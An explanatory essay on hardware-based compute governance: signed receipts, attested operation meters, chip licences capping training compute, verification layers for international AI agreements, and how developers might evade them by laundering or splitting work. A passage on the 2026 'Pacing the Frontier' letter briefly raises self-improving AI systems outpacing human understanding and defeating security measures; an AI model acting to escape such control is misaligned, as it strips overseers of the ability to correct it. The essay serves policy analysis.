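*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that such a list would take about 30 megabytes for a million sources. It describes a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for inference when the whole site is working on one training run. Receipts would expose the false claim because the finished model's receipt would include all the computation used to train it. The developer might respond by "laundering" operations, doing part of the work on unmetered machines and bringing in the results as ordinary data. The proposed log records the amount and hash of all outside data, so an inspector would know where to look but not how much computation had produced the data.

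Even a perfect set of receipts would not automatically give the figure that the law requires. If a small model were trained to imitate a large one, receipts on the large model's answers would add the large model's training compute to the small model's total, although the European Commission's guidelines exclude it. Receipts would also miss the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer then discarded, which the guidelines include.

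### What exists and what is still on paper

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. It draws on 18 interviews with experts and outlines six layers of evidence, each meant to work independently of the others. One uses security features in the chips. Two use outside devices: taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

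The sensors would help inspectors check whether a developer had declared all its work. A trusted cluster would repeat samples of the declared work, and the inspectors would add up how much computing all of it should have taken. If the sensors showed that the chips did substantially more, some work would be missing from the declaration. This check requires a good estimate of the utilisation the developer could have achieved, and Baker and colleagues list making that estimate among the unsolved problems.

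| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting inside a protected area | Research prototypes for ordinary processors | A version for accelerators |
| Confidential computing on GPUs | A commercial product | An attested count of operations across a large cluster |
| Operation counters | Counters on current chips | Protection from the user |
| Guarantee processors and receipts | Designs | A working prototype |
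| Proofs of training | Protocols and tests on small models | Logging on the chips and a trial at frontier scale |
| Taps and sealed sensors | Laboratory tests of power sensors | Tamper-proof enclosures and analysis that resists deception |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

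### An authorised budget of operations

A secure meter would also make it possible to cap training compute, including on chips that the developer owns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes limits that the hardware enforces. Suppose a regulator approves 5 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 H100s. It signs a digital licence that gives each chip an allowance of 2.5 × 10^21 operations. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuits, and a fresh random number in each request prevents the developer from reusing an old licence. The allowance falls as the chip works. At 34 per cent utilisation it lasts for 86 days, after which the chip stops until the regulator signs another licence.

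If each chip had a separate allowance, the first to run out would halt the run, and the unused allowance of any chip that broke down would be lost. The developer would need a shared allowance or a reserve. The allowance would also cover tests, failed attempts and restarts, so a regulator would have to add a margin. An efficient developer could use that margin for a larger run than it had described.

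A developer could also use up one compute budget, save the model, and continue training on other chips with a new licence, so a cap would limit each group of chips but not the total computation used to train the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that splitting tasks remains a risk. Receipts would help, because the second group of chips could detect that the model had already used 5 × 10^25 operations and block further training.

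### "Pacing the Frontier"

Interest in such tools grew in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

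The letter does not call for a slowdown now, and it mentions neither meters nor caps. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi. The same post quotes a criticism by Nate Soares of MIRI, an AI risk research institute, who doubts that security measures would be any use once AI systems were seriously improving themselves. That objection is weaker against a cap on training, which would take effect before such a system existed.

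The letter's tools could include a metered cap, but a cap on each model's training would be poorly suited to its main concern, automated research. Such research consists largely of AI systems writing code and running experiments, so most of its computation is inference and small training runs. None of this would appear on a receipt for the model that benefited from the discoveries. To slow automated research, a regulator would have to limit the total compute a laboratory used for its own work, and distinguish it from the compute used to serve the public. Classifiers that distinguish training from inference would not help, because both uses involve inference.

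In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing. Each laboratory would then want evidence that the others were keeping to it. Totals from attested meters would provide some of that evidence without revealing anyone's model.

### Tampering, cost and the power to stop

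The strongest doubts are about security, because the owner of a chip can take it apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the standard should be tamper-evidence, as in nuclear inspections, where inspectors must be able to detect interference even if they can't prevent it. This standard works well for a meter that only reports, and for companies that would face heavy penalties. It works less well for a cap, because inspectors might find a broken seal months after the developer had finished a forbidden model, and Shavit points out that people could then copy the model undetectably.

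Attestation also relies on the manufacturer's signature, so China's government would have to trust Intel and Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust a Chinese chip maker. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. They suggest open designs that both sides can examine, and scans to check that a finished chip matches its design. Taps and sensors that both sides had vetted would avoid some of this problem, because they do not depend on accurate reports from the AI chip.

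Extra circuits would take up little space on a chip, but nobody has published a measurement of how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip by inspecting everything that enters and leaves it. AccTEE suggests the slowdown could be significant, because its counting added little overhead but the protection around the counting added much more.

If a meter can also stop chips, anyone who holds or steals the signing key could shut down a rival's data centre. With licences that expire, the key holder could do this by refusing a renewal, which might also stop a hospital's software running on the same chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. That reduces the risk of abuse, but it also lets one party block a justified stop. A meter that only reports avoids both risks and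 leaves enforcement to courts and providers.

Chips already in use may be the hardest problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 years to deploy them widely. If work began at the start of 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that firmware updates could bring licences to existing chips within a year, though a chip's owner could attack firmware more easily than a sealed processor. Baker and colleagues note that some taps and sensors could also be fitted to older machines.

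Shavit expects old chips to matter less as new ones become faster, but accepts that because of them the system cannot detect training runs below a certain size. That limit could be high, because a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 38,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is only about 0.6 per cent of the computing power that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.
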